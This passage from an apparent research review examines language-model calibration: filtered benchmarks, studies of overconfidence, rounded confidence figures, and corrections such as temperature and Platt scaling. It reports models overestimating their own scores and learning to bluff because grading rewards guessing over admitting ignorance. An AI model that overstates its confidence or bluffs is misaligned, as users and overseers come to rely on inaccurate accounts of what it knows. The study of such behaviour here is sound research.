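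Bowman and Dahl nevertheless oppose building standard tests this way. Filtering removes questions that test skills the filtering model has mastered, so nobody would notice if a new model lacked them. A new model that makes as many errors as the filtering model, but on different questions, will also get a higher score because the questions it gets wrong were filtered out.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, goes further and calls absolute scores on such tests meaningless as measures of ability. Any model that makes errors will score zero on a test made up only of the questions it got wrong, and similar models will do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on a set of questions where their reasonable judgment differed from the majority's. Bowman also found papers that cited low scores on *Adversarial NLI* as evidence of what language models can't do, without mentioning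 how the questions were collected.

Phang and colleagues are less strict, and think filtered tests can be useful if researchers try a wide range of models and don't judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. They also think the unstable rankings could have an innocent cause, since luck affects the order more when most of the remaining questions are too hard for every model.

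A filtered test can show that a model makes confident errors, and that one model is less confident than another when both are wrong, but not how overconfident a model is on the questions people normally ask. If the filter removed three in ten of the questions a perfectly calibrated model got right, and none of those it got wrong, we would expect the model to score about 41% on the remaining questions it rated at 50%.

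Filtering has less effect on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the filter removes the same share of right answers at every confidence level, the remaining right answers have the same mix of confidence as before, and so do the wrong ones. A right answer is then as likely as before to have higher confidence than a wrong one. Real filters rarely remove right answers this evenly. They are most likely to remove the ones a model gives every time, which tend to be the confident ones, so confidence looks less informative on the filtered test than it is on ordinary questions.

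## What do unselected questions show about models' confidence?

Language models are overconfident even on questions that nobody chose to mislead them, but mostly when their confidence is high. No published test with unselected two-choice questions clearly shows models scoring below chance on the ones they rate as coin flips. Few tests could show this, because models rarely rate an answer as low as 50%.

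### Eleven models and six question sets

The main evidence comes from Michael and colleagues, who tested eleven models, which averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. They answered exam-style questions in science, reading and logic, true-or-false questions, and questions about life expectancy. In the sixth set, HaluEval, they rated answers supplied by the researchers. About half of those answers were deliberately false, so this set was designed to mislead models.

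The averages below, worked out from the paper's tables, show how much the result depends on the questions.

| Question set | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 91% | 96% |
| SAT (reading) | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT (logic) | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval (life expectancy) | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval (supplied answers) | 69% | 52% |

Pooling all the questions gives about 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both figures are lower than the published averages, but confidence exceeds accuracy by nine points in both cases.

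The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. They were slightly more confident on the logic questions than on the reading questions, although their accuracy was 36 points lower. The logic average combines four models that got more than 95% right with the other seven, which got between 29% and 45% right and reported average confidence of 64% to 90%.

### BoolQ near 50% confidence

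Of the six sets, only BoolQ has models choose between two answers. Its questions come from Google searches, so they are closer than quiz questions to what people ordinarily ask. But the answers aren't balanced, since about six in ten are "yes".

Michael and colleagues plot BoolQ accuracy by confidence bin but don't print the accuracies or the number of answers in each bin. It is also unclear which bin includes answers at exactly 50%, because the formula for calibration error puts them in the bin below 50% and the caption of the calibration plot puts them in the bin above.

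The printed averages still limit how many answers could have had confidence of 50% or lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence on BoolQ was 99.35%. Each answer at 50% or lower is at least 50 points short of full confidence, so at most 32 of the model's 2,503 answers can have been that low. It got about 378 questions wrong, so it gave more than nine in ten of its wrong answers with confidence above 50%.

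OpenAI's o3 was less sure, with an average confidence of 82.6% and an accuracy of 86.1%. Its calibration error was 0.04, or 4 points, only slightly more than the 3.5-point gap between its confidence and accuracy, so bins in which o3 was overconfident can have contributed very little to that error. A bin with 52% confidence and 41% accuracy is still possible, but it could hold at most about 5% of o3's answers.

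For the other ten models, the calibration error is about the same as the average overconfidence, so nearly all their well-filled bins were overconfident. That is compatible with a dip but doesn't require one. Low-confidence bins are also unreliable when they hold few answers. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) attributes sharp jumps in its calibration plots mainly to this problem, and its curves were much steadier with smoothing instead of bins.

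Data cleaning may have removed some of the most relevant answers. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 replies across their question sets, such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure". They then kept only the questions for which all eleven models gave usable answers, so one such reply could remove a question for every model. This filter cut BoolQ from 3,270 questions to 2,503.

Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from errors in the answer key. Six models from four companies scored between 84% and 86% on BoolQ. Wrong or disputable answers in the key could have capped their scores, but the models could also be making the same mistakes. On a different test, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that correcting grading mistakes raised accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet. Such mistakes matter mainly at high confidence,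 as they do on filtered tests.

### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

LifeEval tests confidence on questions whose true probabilities are known. A model might read that an American man has lived to at least 25, guess his age at death, and say how sure it is that the guess is within five years. The researchers compute the true chance from US life tables. For a guess of 78, it is

chance = sum over ages 73 to 83 of (chance of reaching that age × chance of dying at that age)

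The sex and minimum age vary between questions, and the margin is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers define difficulty by how likely the best possible guess is to fall within the margin. This avoids using a model's own accuracy to decide which questions are hard, which is one of the practices that exaggerate the hard-easy effect in studies of people.

With a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the true chance was 92.0%. Michael and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, which is the same regression explanation that has been given for people.

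The models guessed well. Ten of the eleven were right between 53% and 55% of the time, while the best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average. The models differed much more in how their confidence changed as questions got harder. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed, so its overconfidence grew by almost exactly one point for each point of added difficulty. The average increase was 0.73 points for chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models.

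Reasoning models may have done better partly because they had memorized the life tables, which are public. Claude Sonnet 4, as judge, found strong signs of specific table values in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's replies and 50.1% of o3's, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 replies. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was also well calibrated, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

LifeEval can't show the dip below chance at 50% confidence, because blind guessing on its questions wouldn't be right half the time. A model that gives 50% confidence to a one-year range with a 10% chance of being right is badly overconfident, but that doesn't mean it did worse than blind guessing.

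Models also misjudge difficulty in exams. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam. They recognised the hardest tasks as hard, but their ratings of the other tasks were barely related to how often they succeeded.

### Making questions harder without selecting them

Translating questions can make them harder for a model without selecting the ones it gets wrong. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* used 500 four-choice exam questions, professionally translated into 16 African languages. Seven models were about half as accurate in those languages as in English, and their calibration error, based on token probabilities, was 19 points higher. Their confidence was also less informative, with a 0.60 chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 0.82 in English.

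The study then started with the hardest English questions and added easier ones until English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages. The gap in how well confidence separated right from wrong answers almost disappeared, and calibration was 9 points worse in English, because models had answered many of the hardest English questions confidently and wrongly. But the study had ranked difficulty by the errors of up to 5,226 other models, so the hard English questions had been selected because models got them wrong.

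This comparison resembles one Juslin and colleagues made between human data sets of equal accuracy, in which selected questions produced more overconfidence than random ones. Here too, selected questions produce more overconfidence at the same accuracy, but models are still badly overconfident on questions that were only translated. The comparison is imperfect because models may also be less confident in a language they handle poorly. When the study instead compared questions of equal English difficulty, 54% to 91% of the gap in separating right from wrong answers remained.

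A model can be overconfident near 50% confidence without being overconfident at higher levels. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Qwen's English answers were 36% correct at 45% confidence and 47% correct at 55%, but 75% correct at 75% and 92% correct at 83%. The two lower bins contained 277 and 244 questions, so luck is unlikely to explain why accuracy fell below confidence in them.

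The way the study adjusted the confidence figures may have contributed. It rescaled all of Qwen's token probabilities with a single number chosen to fit them as a whole, and one number can't correct both ends of a curve that has the wrong shape. In Arabic, Qwen's accuracy at 45% and 55% confidence was within about two points of its confidence. The questions have more than two options, so none of these results is a dip below chance.

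### Round numbers

Reasoning models rounded their confidence less often than chat models on LifeEval. Multiples of 5% made up 61.1% of the reasoning models' confidence figures and 91.4% of the chat models'. The two groups overlap, however. The share was 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, and 48.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model.

Newer models round too. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 different numbers. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. On a scale from 3 to 38, fewer than one in five whole numbers is a multiple of five, but 58% to 68% of the replies still were. In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found that two models gave only multiples of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

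Rounding can explain why a model that leans slightly towards an answer rates it at exactly 50%, a step missing from the weak-cue explanation. A model that rounds to the nearest ten writes "50%" even when it gives its answer a probability of 54%. If the cues behind such leanings are misleading, they cause the errors, and rounding moves those errors to 50%, where they look like wrong guesses.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) recovers some of the detail that rounding hides by averaging over all the digits a model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the digits it did write. On each of four data sets, a model's stated confidence took at most 12 different values, while these averages took at least 630.

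More often, models give high confidence ratings when they are uncertain. The most common ratings in Dai and Wang's study were 90, 95 and 100, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers it rated at 100. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that older models gave ratings above 80% whether they were right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that the worst failures occurred when the token probabilities were spread out but the model still gave a high confidence rating. Many answers that really are coin flips therefore fall outside the 50% bin, and the few answers in it may be unusual.

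### Questions nobody can know

A model has to guess when no available knowledge bears on a question. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included 50 four-choice questions of this kind, such as what colour a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner was on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models answered each question three times.

The models usually gave 25% confidence, as they should for a blind guess, but the better ones scored far above chance instead of dipping below it. Whatever made these models favour one option over the others helped them more than it hurt.

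The hints may have come from the one person who wrote all the questions and chose the wrong options. A person's idea of a plausible kiosk colour may differ from the actual colour in a way a model can pick up. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question got 28% right, close to chance. The test had only 50 questions, so its result is modest evidence that models' hunches help when they report having no idea. The result may not carry over to two-choice questions.

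### Football games and trivia

It is hard to select upcoming games for surprising results, as the basketball predictions in the earlier human research showed. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard predict every American professional football game over ten weeks in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, although ChatGPT missed the last week. They rated their confidence on a scale from 50%, labelled "Toss-Up", to 100%.

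ChatGPT got 66.4% of its 134 predictions right and estimated its score at 67.1%. Bard got 56.7% of its 150 right and estimated 65.7%. Both scored above 50% overall, but the article doesn't report their accuracy on predictions they rated at 50% confidence.

Two later experiments used two-choice trivia. In the first, people and models answered 22 questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The second had 30 questions about unpublished data from one university, including course ratings and bookstore prices. Each model took each test 100 times and estimated its score after answering.

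| Test and respondent | Right answers | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 22 questions, people | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| 22 questions, ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| 22 questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| 22 questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| 22 questions, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| 30 questions, people | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| 30 questions, ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| 30 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 20.2 |
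| 30 questions, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| 30 questions, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

People's estimates on the first test were below half, much like those of the Konstanz students, who underestimated their scores on random city pairs. Most models overestimated their scores, and finishing the task didn't reliably correct their estimates. In a drawing game, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified an average of 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.4.

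Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 45% on the first trivia test and Claude Haiku scored 47% on the second. Both scores are below chance, but they could easily be due to luck. Someone tossing a coin would get 10 or fewer of 22 questions right about 42% of the time, and 14 or fewer of 30 about 43% of the time. Gemini's 100 sessions add little evidence because it evidently gave mostly the same answers each time. Its score had a standard deviation of 1.1 between sessions, compared with 2.3 for coin tosses, so the sessions are closer to one attempt at 22 questions than to 2,200 separate guesses.

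Gemini's right answers also tended to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, so its less confident answers were probably right less than 45% of the time. This result comes closest to showing a dip on questions that weren't filtered by models' errors. But it is based on only 22 questions, and the article doesn't give the accuracy of answers rated near 50%.

### Randomly drawn facts

The clearest test would draw two-choice questions at random from a defined population and report accuracy at 50% confidence. No published study of language models seems to have done this. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar format for 50,000 city comparisons, and Lehmann and colleagues paired entities at random within the two halves of each range, but neither study reports accuracy at 50% confidence.

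*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tests calibration on facts about how entities are related, using multiple-choice questions built from templates. Calibration was much worse on a second benchmark, which asks models to pick the right continuation of a text. The scores of competing continuations often differed only slightly, so confidence stayed close to that of a random guess. Confidence near chance can therefore come from how researchers calculate it from the scores.

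### Possible causes of real overconfidence

In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel quotes Oppenheimer as saying, "We still don't know exactly how AI estimates its confidence". Researchers have proposed several causes, which imply different results for the 50% bin.

Training and grading may reward guessing, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and scores better when it gives the actual text a higher probability. If it gave too much total probability to the outputs it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score, so training tends to remove the excess. This keeps a pretrained model roughly calibrated overall, but doesn't guarantee calibration on every topic.

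Later training and testing often give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any answer with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know", so models learn to bluff. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews give no credit for admitting ignorance.

The theory that models guess because guesses are rewarded explains why they answer when they should abstain, but not why they score below chance. On a two-choice question, a model does best by guessing the more likely option. The paper also proves a minimum error rate for multiple-choice questions, but with two options that minimum never exceeds 50%, so it doesn't account for below-chance scores either.

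Preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards replies that people rate highly, could add to the problem. Michael and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer replies that sound sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

A simple way to picture the effect is to suppose that training triples a calibrated model's log-odds without changing its answers.

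| Confidence before, and accuracy | Confidence after |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 65% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 70% | 93% |
| 80% | 98% |

The model becomes very overconfident at higher confidence levels, but the questions it rates at 50% stay there, and it still gets half of them right. Preference training could push accuracy on these questions below 50% only if it also changed the model's answers, by teaching it to favour wrong options that people like. The model's confidence in those wrong answers would also have to stay near 50%.

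*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that models are also more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own. This bias would lower accuracy among answers rated 50% only if the model would otherwise have rated some of them below 50%. On a two-choice question, a consistent model would already have switched from such an answer to the other option.

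Finally, models may copy confidence figures from human text. Cash and colleagues raise this possibility, and Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because those numbers are common in training data. The first trivia test weakly supports the idea of copying. The models' accuracy on each question was not significantly related to people's, yet Claude Sonnet's confidence correlated moderately with people's confidence (0.46). ChatGPT's and Claude Haiku's confidence did not correlate significantly with people's, and a correlation over 22 questions is imprecise.

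If the number a model copies is unrelated to whether its answer is right, copying would act like random response error. It would make the model overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom, so this kind of copying shouldn't produce a dip either.

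## How can the explanations be told apart, and can the dip be corrected?

One experiment with questions such as which of two rivers is longer could separate most of these causes. The researcher would set the range of the 50% bin in advance, collect enough answers in it, ask every question with the two options in both orders, check whether the errors repeat on new questions, and compare randomly drawn questions with filtered ones.

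### Enough answers in a bin fixed in advance

Before seeing any results, the researcher decides which answers count as near coin flips, for example those with 50% to 55% confidence in the chosen option. This prevents anyone from picking out the worst bin afterwards. The researcher also records which option the model chose and scores that choice, which avoids the scoring error in KalshiBench.

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the dip. If the true accuracy in the bin is p, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference from one half with

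n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True accuracy in the bin | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 48% | about 4,900 |
| 45% | about 780 |
| 41% | about 240 |
| 40% | about 195 |
| 35% | about 85 |

The KalshiBench bins just above 50% were smaller than any of these, and filling a larger bin takes many questions. If one answer in twenty falls in the bin, collecting 780 answers there requires about 15,600 questions. At that rate, the 2,503 BoolQ questions that Michael and colleagues kept would yield about 125 answers in the bin, enough to detect a drop to 38% but not one to 45%.

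The formula assumes that the answers are independent, and repeated questions break that assumption. Lehmann and colleagues used 12 prompts for each pair of entities. If answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.5, then 780 answers from 65 pairs are only as informative as about 120 independent ones. Pairs that share an entity cause a similar problem. Each of the 25 cities in the first Konstanz experiment appeared in 24 pairs, so one badly misjudged city could lead to two dozen wrong answers. A researcher with a long enough list of rivers can avoid this by using each river only once.

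### Both orders and both wordings

Next, the researcher asks every question with the options in both orders, averages the two probabilities for each option, and takes the option with the higher average as the model's answer. For yes-or-no questions, "yes" should be the correct answer half the time, both overall and within each topic. A dip caused by a default answer or an uneven answer key will then disappear.

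When a model's probabilities are averaged over both orders of the options, a result of 50% can come from two confident answers. For example, the model might give the Danube 95% when the question names it first and 5% when it comes second. Researchers should therefore keep the probability from each order and report such cases separately.

Another test is to ask which river is shorter, as Lehmann and colleagues did in half of their prompts. A model that treats fame as a sign of length will pick the famous river when asked for the longer one and the obscure river when asked for the shorter one. But a model that just tends to output famous names will pick the famous river both times, so it will be right exactly once per pair, and its accuracy across the two wordings will be 50%, with no dip. A dip that remains across both wordings must therefore come from what the model infers about the rivers.

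### Reversing the answers on new questions

Below-chance answers carry information, so reversing them should help. But the reversal has to be tested on new questions, because reversing the answers that revealed the dip always turns 41% into 59%, even if the dip was bad luck. The researcher has to decide to reverse the bin using one batch of questions, then score the reversed answers on a new batch. They will be right about half the time if the first result was bad luck, and more than half the time if the errors are systematic.

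On two-choice questions, testing whether reversing the answers helps on a new batch is the same calculation as testing whether the dip repeats, since reversal turns an accuracy of a into 1 − a. Varying the new batch gives extra information, because reversal may work on questions from the same source and fail on questions from another.

Researchers in other fields have used the test with mixed results. *The Significance of User Characteristics for Reposting Prediction on X* (2025) examined models that predicted users' reposts from the content of posts and did badly on unfamiliar topics. Inverting one model's predictions captured many more of the actual reposts, but most of the predicted reposts still didn't happen. A reversed pattern alone therefore doesn't explain the model's poor results.

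*Supervised Learning and Anti-learning of Colorectal Cancer Classes and Survival Rates* (2013), by contrast, reports classifiers that scored slightly below 50% on unseen patients and predicted better than any ordinary method when their output was inverted. In one comparison, the best ordinary result was 46.3% and the best inverted result was 58.5%. These percentages match 19 and 24 of 41 cases. If the test set was that small, luck could easily explain the difference.

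Below-chance scores can also come from the way a test divides its data. Suppose a data set has 50 "yes" cases and 50 "no" cases, and a program predicts each case by taking the more common answer among the other 99. When a "yes" is held out, 49 "yes" and 50 "no" cases remain, so the program predicts "no". The reverse happens when a "no" is held out, so the program gets all 100 cases wrong. In *Teaching Key Machine Learning Principles Using Anti-learning Datasets* (2020), a simple classifier likewise got every held-out case wrong on three constructed data sets, so inverting its output would have made every answer correct. In the yes-or-no example, inversion works only because of how the test holds out cases. On a case from outside the data set, the inverted program would be right half the time.

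### A random draw against a filtered set

To test for selection, a researcher draws one set of questions at random from a defined population, such as all pairs from a list of 1,000 rivers. A second set comes from the same population but includes only questions a model got wrong. The model then answers both sets again, which gives it another chance at questions it missed through an unlucky guess.

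The researcher sorts the questions in each set by whether a cue such as fame helps, misleads or is absent because the two rivers are equally famous, which gives six groups. Suppose that in the 50% bin, every question in a group has the same chance of being answered correctly, and that the filter keeps questions the model failed twice.

| Fame | Accuracy | Share of random draw | Share of filtered set |
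|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Misleads | 35% | 30% | 57% |
| Absent | 50% | 20% | 23% |

The bin's accuracy is 55.5% in the random draw and 45.5% in the filtered set, although accuracy within each group is the same in both. In this example, the filter causes the dip by selecting more questions with a misleading cue. If accuracy also fell within the groups, the filter would be selecting errors that fame doesn't explain.

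Groups of different questions may differ in more than the cue. Adding a cue to a question and leaving the rest unchanged avoids this problem. *Wrong and More Confident* tested 60 economics problems with and without an irrelevant passage that looked relevant. With the passage, accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The models also rated the problems as easier when the passage was included. These are not two-choice questions, but if models react similarly to misleading cues about rivers, they will make many of the resulting errors with high confidence, outside the 50% bin.

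The psychologist Egon Brunswik objected to experiments that give every combination of cues equal weight. He thought such designs destroy the natural links between cues and can produce combinations that never occur in the world (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004, *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*). The six groups are still useful for finding the cause of a dip, but to learn whether the dip occurs on ordinary questions, the researcher has to weight each group by its share of the random draw, as in the table.

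### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Large bin, scored by chosen answer | Both orders, balanced key | Answers reversed on new questions | Random draw against filtered set | Cue helps, misleads or is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck or scoring error | Dip disappears | No dip | About 50% right, or fewer | No dip in random draw | No dip to explain |
| Default answer with uneven key | Dip remains | Dip disappears | Above 50% only while the key stays uneven | Depends on each set's key | Little difference |
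| Misleading cue | Dip remains | Dip remains | Above 50% where the cue still misleads | Deeper in filtered set | Below 50% only where the cue misleads |
| Selected questions | Dip remains | Dip remains | Above 50% only on questions selected the same way | Dip only in filtered set | More misleading cases in filtered set |
| Real fault in confidence | Dip remains | Dip remains | Above 50% on a random draw | Dip in both | Below 50% with groups at their natural shares |

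The last three explanations overlap, because selection and a real fault both usually produce below-chance scores through misleading cues. Testing a random draw of questions matters most, because it shows whether errors outnumber right answers without selection.

### Temperature scaling and fitted shifts

The most popular correction for overconfidence can't remove the dip. Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made popular, divides a model's log-odds by one number, the temperature T:

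new log-odds = old log-odds / T

In temperature scaling, researchers choose the temperature T by fitting it to questions with known answers. With T = 2, a confidence of 70% becomes 60% and one of 55% becomes 52.5%. However large T is, the preferred option of a two-choice question never falls below 50%, so the model's answer stays the same. If the bin's accuracy is 41%, the closest this method can get is 50%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the log-odds that never changes the chosen answer.

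*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing directly causes another, then rescaled the probabilities. A higher temperature improved one model's calibration but corrected none of its wrong answers.

Temperature scaling can nevertheless make a dip disappear from a table, because it moves answers between bins, as *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out. With T = 2, answers that had 60% to 69% confidence move into the 50–60% bin. If that bin already held 100 answers with 41% accuracy and gains 200 with 62% accuracy, its overall accuracy rises to 55%, even though the original 100 answers are no more accurate than before.

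Platt scaling adds a second fitted number, b, which shifts the log-odds:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that applying the shift to the probability of "yes" corrects a model that predicts "yes" too often or too rarely. For example, the forecaster who knows nothing gives forecasts around 50% on a test where 40% of events happen. With a = 1 and b = −0.41, a forecast of 55% becomes 45%, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". All forecasts between 50% and 60% change the same way, and their accuracy rises from 40% to 60%.

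Evidence from other tasks suggests that the shift matters. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that temperature scaling alone often left systematic errors in the probabilities. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) also attributes Platt scaling's good results to the shift. But a shift fitted to one base rate fails on another. In KalshiBench, a far larger share of company questions than election questions resolved to "yes", so one shift couldn't suit both topics.

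Shifting the probability of "yes", or of the first option, does not correct errors caused by a misleading cue on a balanced test. When the more famous river is the wrong answer, it is listed first as often as second, so the best-fitting shift is close to zero.

Researchers can also fit Platt scaling to whether the chosen answer was right, which could turn 50% confidence into 41%. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes another method that could do this, replacing a model's stated confidence with its past success rate on similar tasks where it reported similar confidence. On a task with many possible answers, the correction just makes the confidence more accurate, but on a two-choice question it also implies that the other option is more likely to be right, so anyone who believes it should switch.

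### When reversal does harm

Reversing a model's answers helps only while most of those answers are wrong. *CheXbreak* (2021) tested whether flipping the predictions most likely to be wrong would improve models that read chest X-rays, and warns that flipping makes a model worse if it reverses more right predictions than wrong ones.

Suppose answers in a model's 50% bin are right 41% of the time on a filtered test and 55% of the time on ordinary questions. A program could keep these answers, reverse them, or replace each with a coin toss.

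| Treatment of the bin | Filtered test | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the answers | 41% | 55% |
| Reverse them | 59% | 45% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |

With these figures, reversing the answers raises the overall score only if more than about 36% of the questions resemble the filtered test. Tossing a coin instead removes the dip but lowers the score on ordinary questions by five points. The program, not the model, would have to toss the coin, because models are poor at picking at random.

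Milder corrections can also do harm. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied thirteen models that gave the probability that another model's answer was correct, in eight domains from mathematics to summaries. Platt scaling fitted on one domain did harm in 34% of cases when applied to another. Temperature scaling fitted to just 16 labelled examples from the new domain did harm in 9% of cases.

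### Which questions should confidence fit?

Whether a dip on a filtered test is a real fault depends on which questions the model's confidence is meant to fit. Afrin and Shihab call calibration "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge". A model that is well calibrated on a random draw of rivers can be badly calibrated on the pairs a filter keeps.

One view is that a respondent should give answers that fit the world in which it learned its cues. This view goes back to Brunswik, who wanted psychologists to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student for four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. The 180 situations were a fair sample of what she normally saw. On this view, a test full of exceptions to the learned cues is weak evidence of whether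 someone's confidence is sound.

An experiment by Juslin, described in Koriat (2017), supports this view. Juslin asked some participants to select questions that would test people's knowledge. People were strongly overconfident on the selected questions but not on randomly drawn ones.

There is also a practical argument against training a model to correct the dip. If a filter removes half of the questions a calibrated model answers correctly, the model's remaining answers at 70% confidence will be right only 54% of the time. A model trained to report 54% for those answers would be underconfident by 16 points when ordinary users ask similar questions.

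The other view is that a careful respondent should expect test questions to be tricky. Phan and colleagues write that models that do badly on *Humanity's Last Exam* "should be calibrated, recognizing their uncertainty". A respondent that knows it is taking an exam has some evidence about how the questions were chosen, and should not ignore it.

On two-choice questions, this advice has an awkward consequence near 50%. Let v be a cue's validity on ordinary questions and t the share of questions that someone planted because the cue fails on them. The chance that the cue is right is then

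(1 − t)v

For a cue with 55% validity, this falls below one half once t exceeds 9%. A respondent that suspects one question in ten is a trap should therefore answer against its weak cues, but if it is wrong, it will do worse than if it had followed them. It should answer against a cue with 91% validity only if more than 45% of the questions are traps.

A model can't satisfy both views unless it can tell the two kinds of question apart. Afrin and Shihab proved that no correction can guarantee calibration on a new set of questions without labelled answers from that set or further assumptions. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on questions from one source and 25% on questions from another, and nothing in the wording reveals the source. Whatever confidence the model reports will be off by at least 25 percentage points for at least one of the sources.

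The dip therefore seems to be a real fault if it appears on a random sample of the questions the model is meant to answer. On a filtered test, the dip is a fault only if the model had, or could have inferred, information about how the questions were chosen.

### Telling respondents what to expect

People adjust their confidence when they learn that a test is hard, but not very precisely. In a 1987 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, people who got feedback on a few especially hard questions at the start were less overconfident on the rest of the test. Sieck and colleagues suggest that the feedback made people expect more tricky questions. Pulford and Colman (1997) write in *Overconfidence* that those who had thought they were doing well overcompensated and became underconfident.

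In 1980, Fischhoff and Slovic warned people that it might be impossible to distinguish drawings by Asian children from drawings by European children, but this reduced overconfidence by only about 5 per cent. Pulford and Colman gave students the right answer after every question and found no significant effect on overconfidence. They also argue that feedback can't help much when a test mixes easy and hard questions, because people still don't know which kind comes next. The same problem would arise with a mixture of ordinary and misleading questions.

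No published experiment seems to have told language models that a filter chose the questions and then measured their confidence. Kumaran and colleagues came fairly close when they falsely warned models that "some questions may have NO correct answer among the options" and let them decline to answer. Models were more likely to decline the questions on which they had been less confident, but the researchers measured that confidence before the warning, so the results don't show whether the warning changed it.

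A prompt that invites models to look for faults can also make them worse at ordinary questions. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave models pairs of mechanics problems, one solvable and one made impossible by a change, such as a load that would already have collapsed the beam. They retested four models, allowing "flawed" as a reply and asking them to explain any defect. Three of the four rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

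Experiencing failure makes some models less overconfident. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models nine programming tasks in a row, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model would succeed at half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its confidence somewhat and learned to decline about half the tasks, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. At the end, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Asking for better calibration may help even less. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), an instruction to be calibrated did not significantly change three models' average confidence.

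The researcher could easily add the missing experiment to the comparison of random and filtered questions by presenting each set with no description, with a note that the questions were drawn at random, or with a note that models had got them wrong. If the note about wrong answers lowers confidence on both sets, the model is responding to the description. If confidence is lower on the filtered set even without a note, the model can recognise some misleading questions by itself. In the 50% bin, the researcher should also check whether the model changes its answers, because its confidence in the chosen option can hardly fall on a two-choice question.
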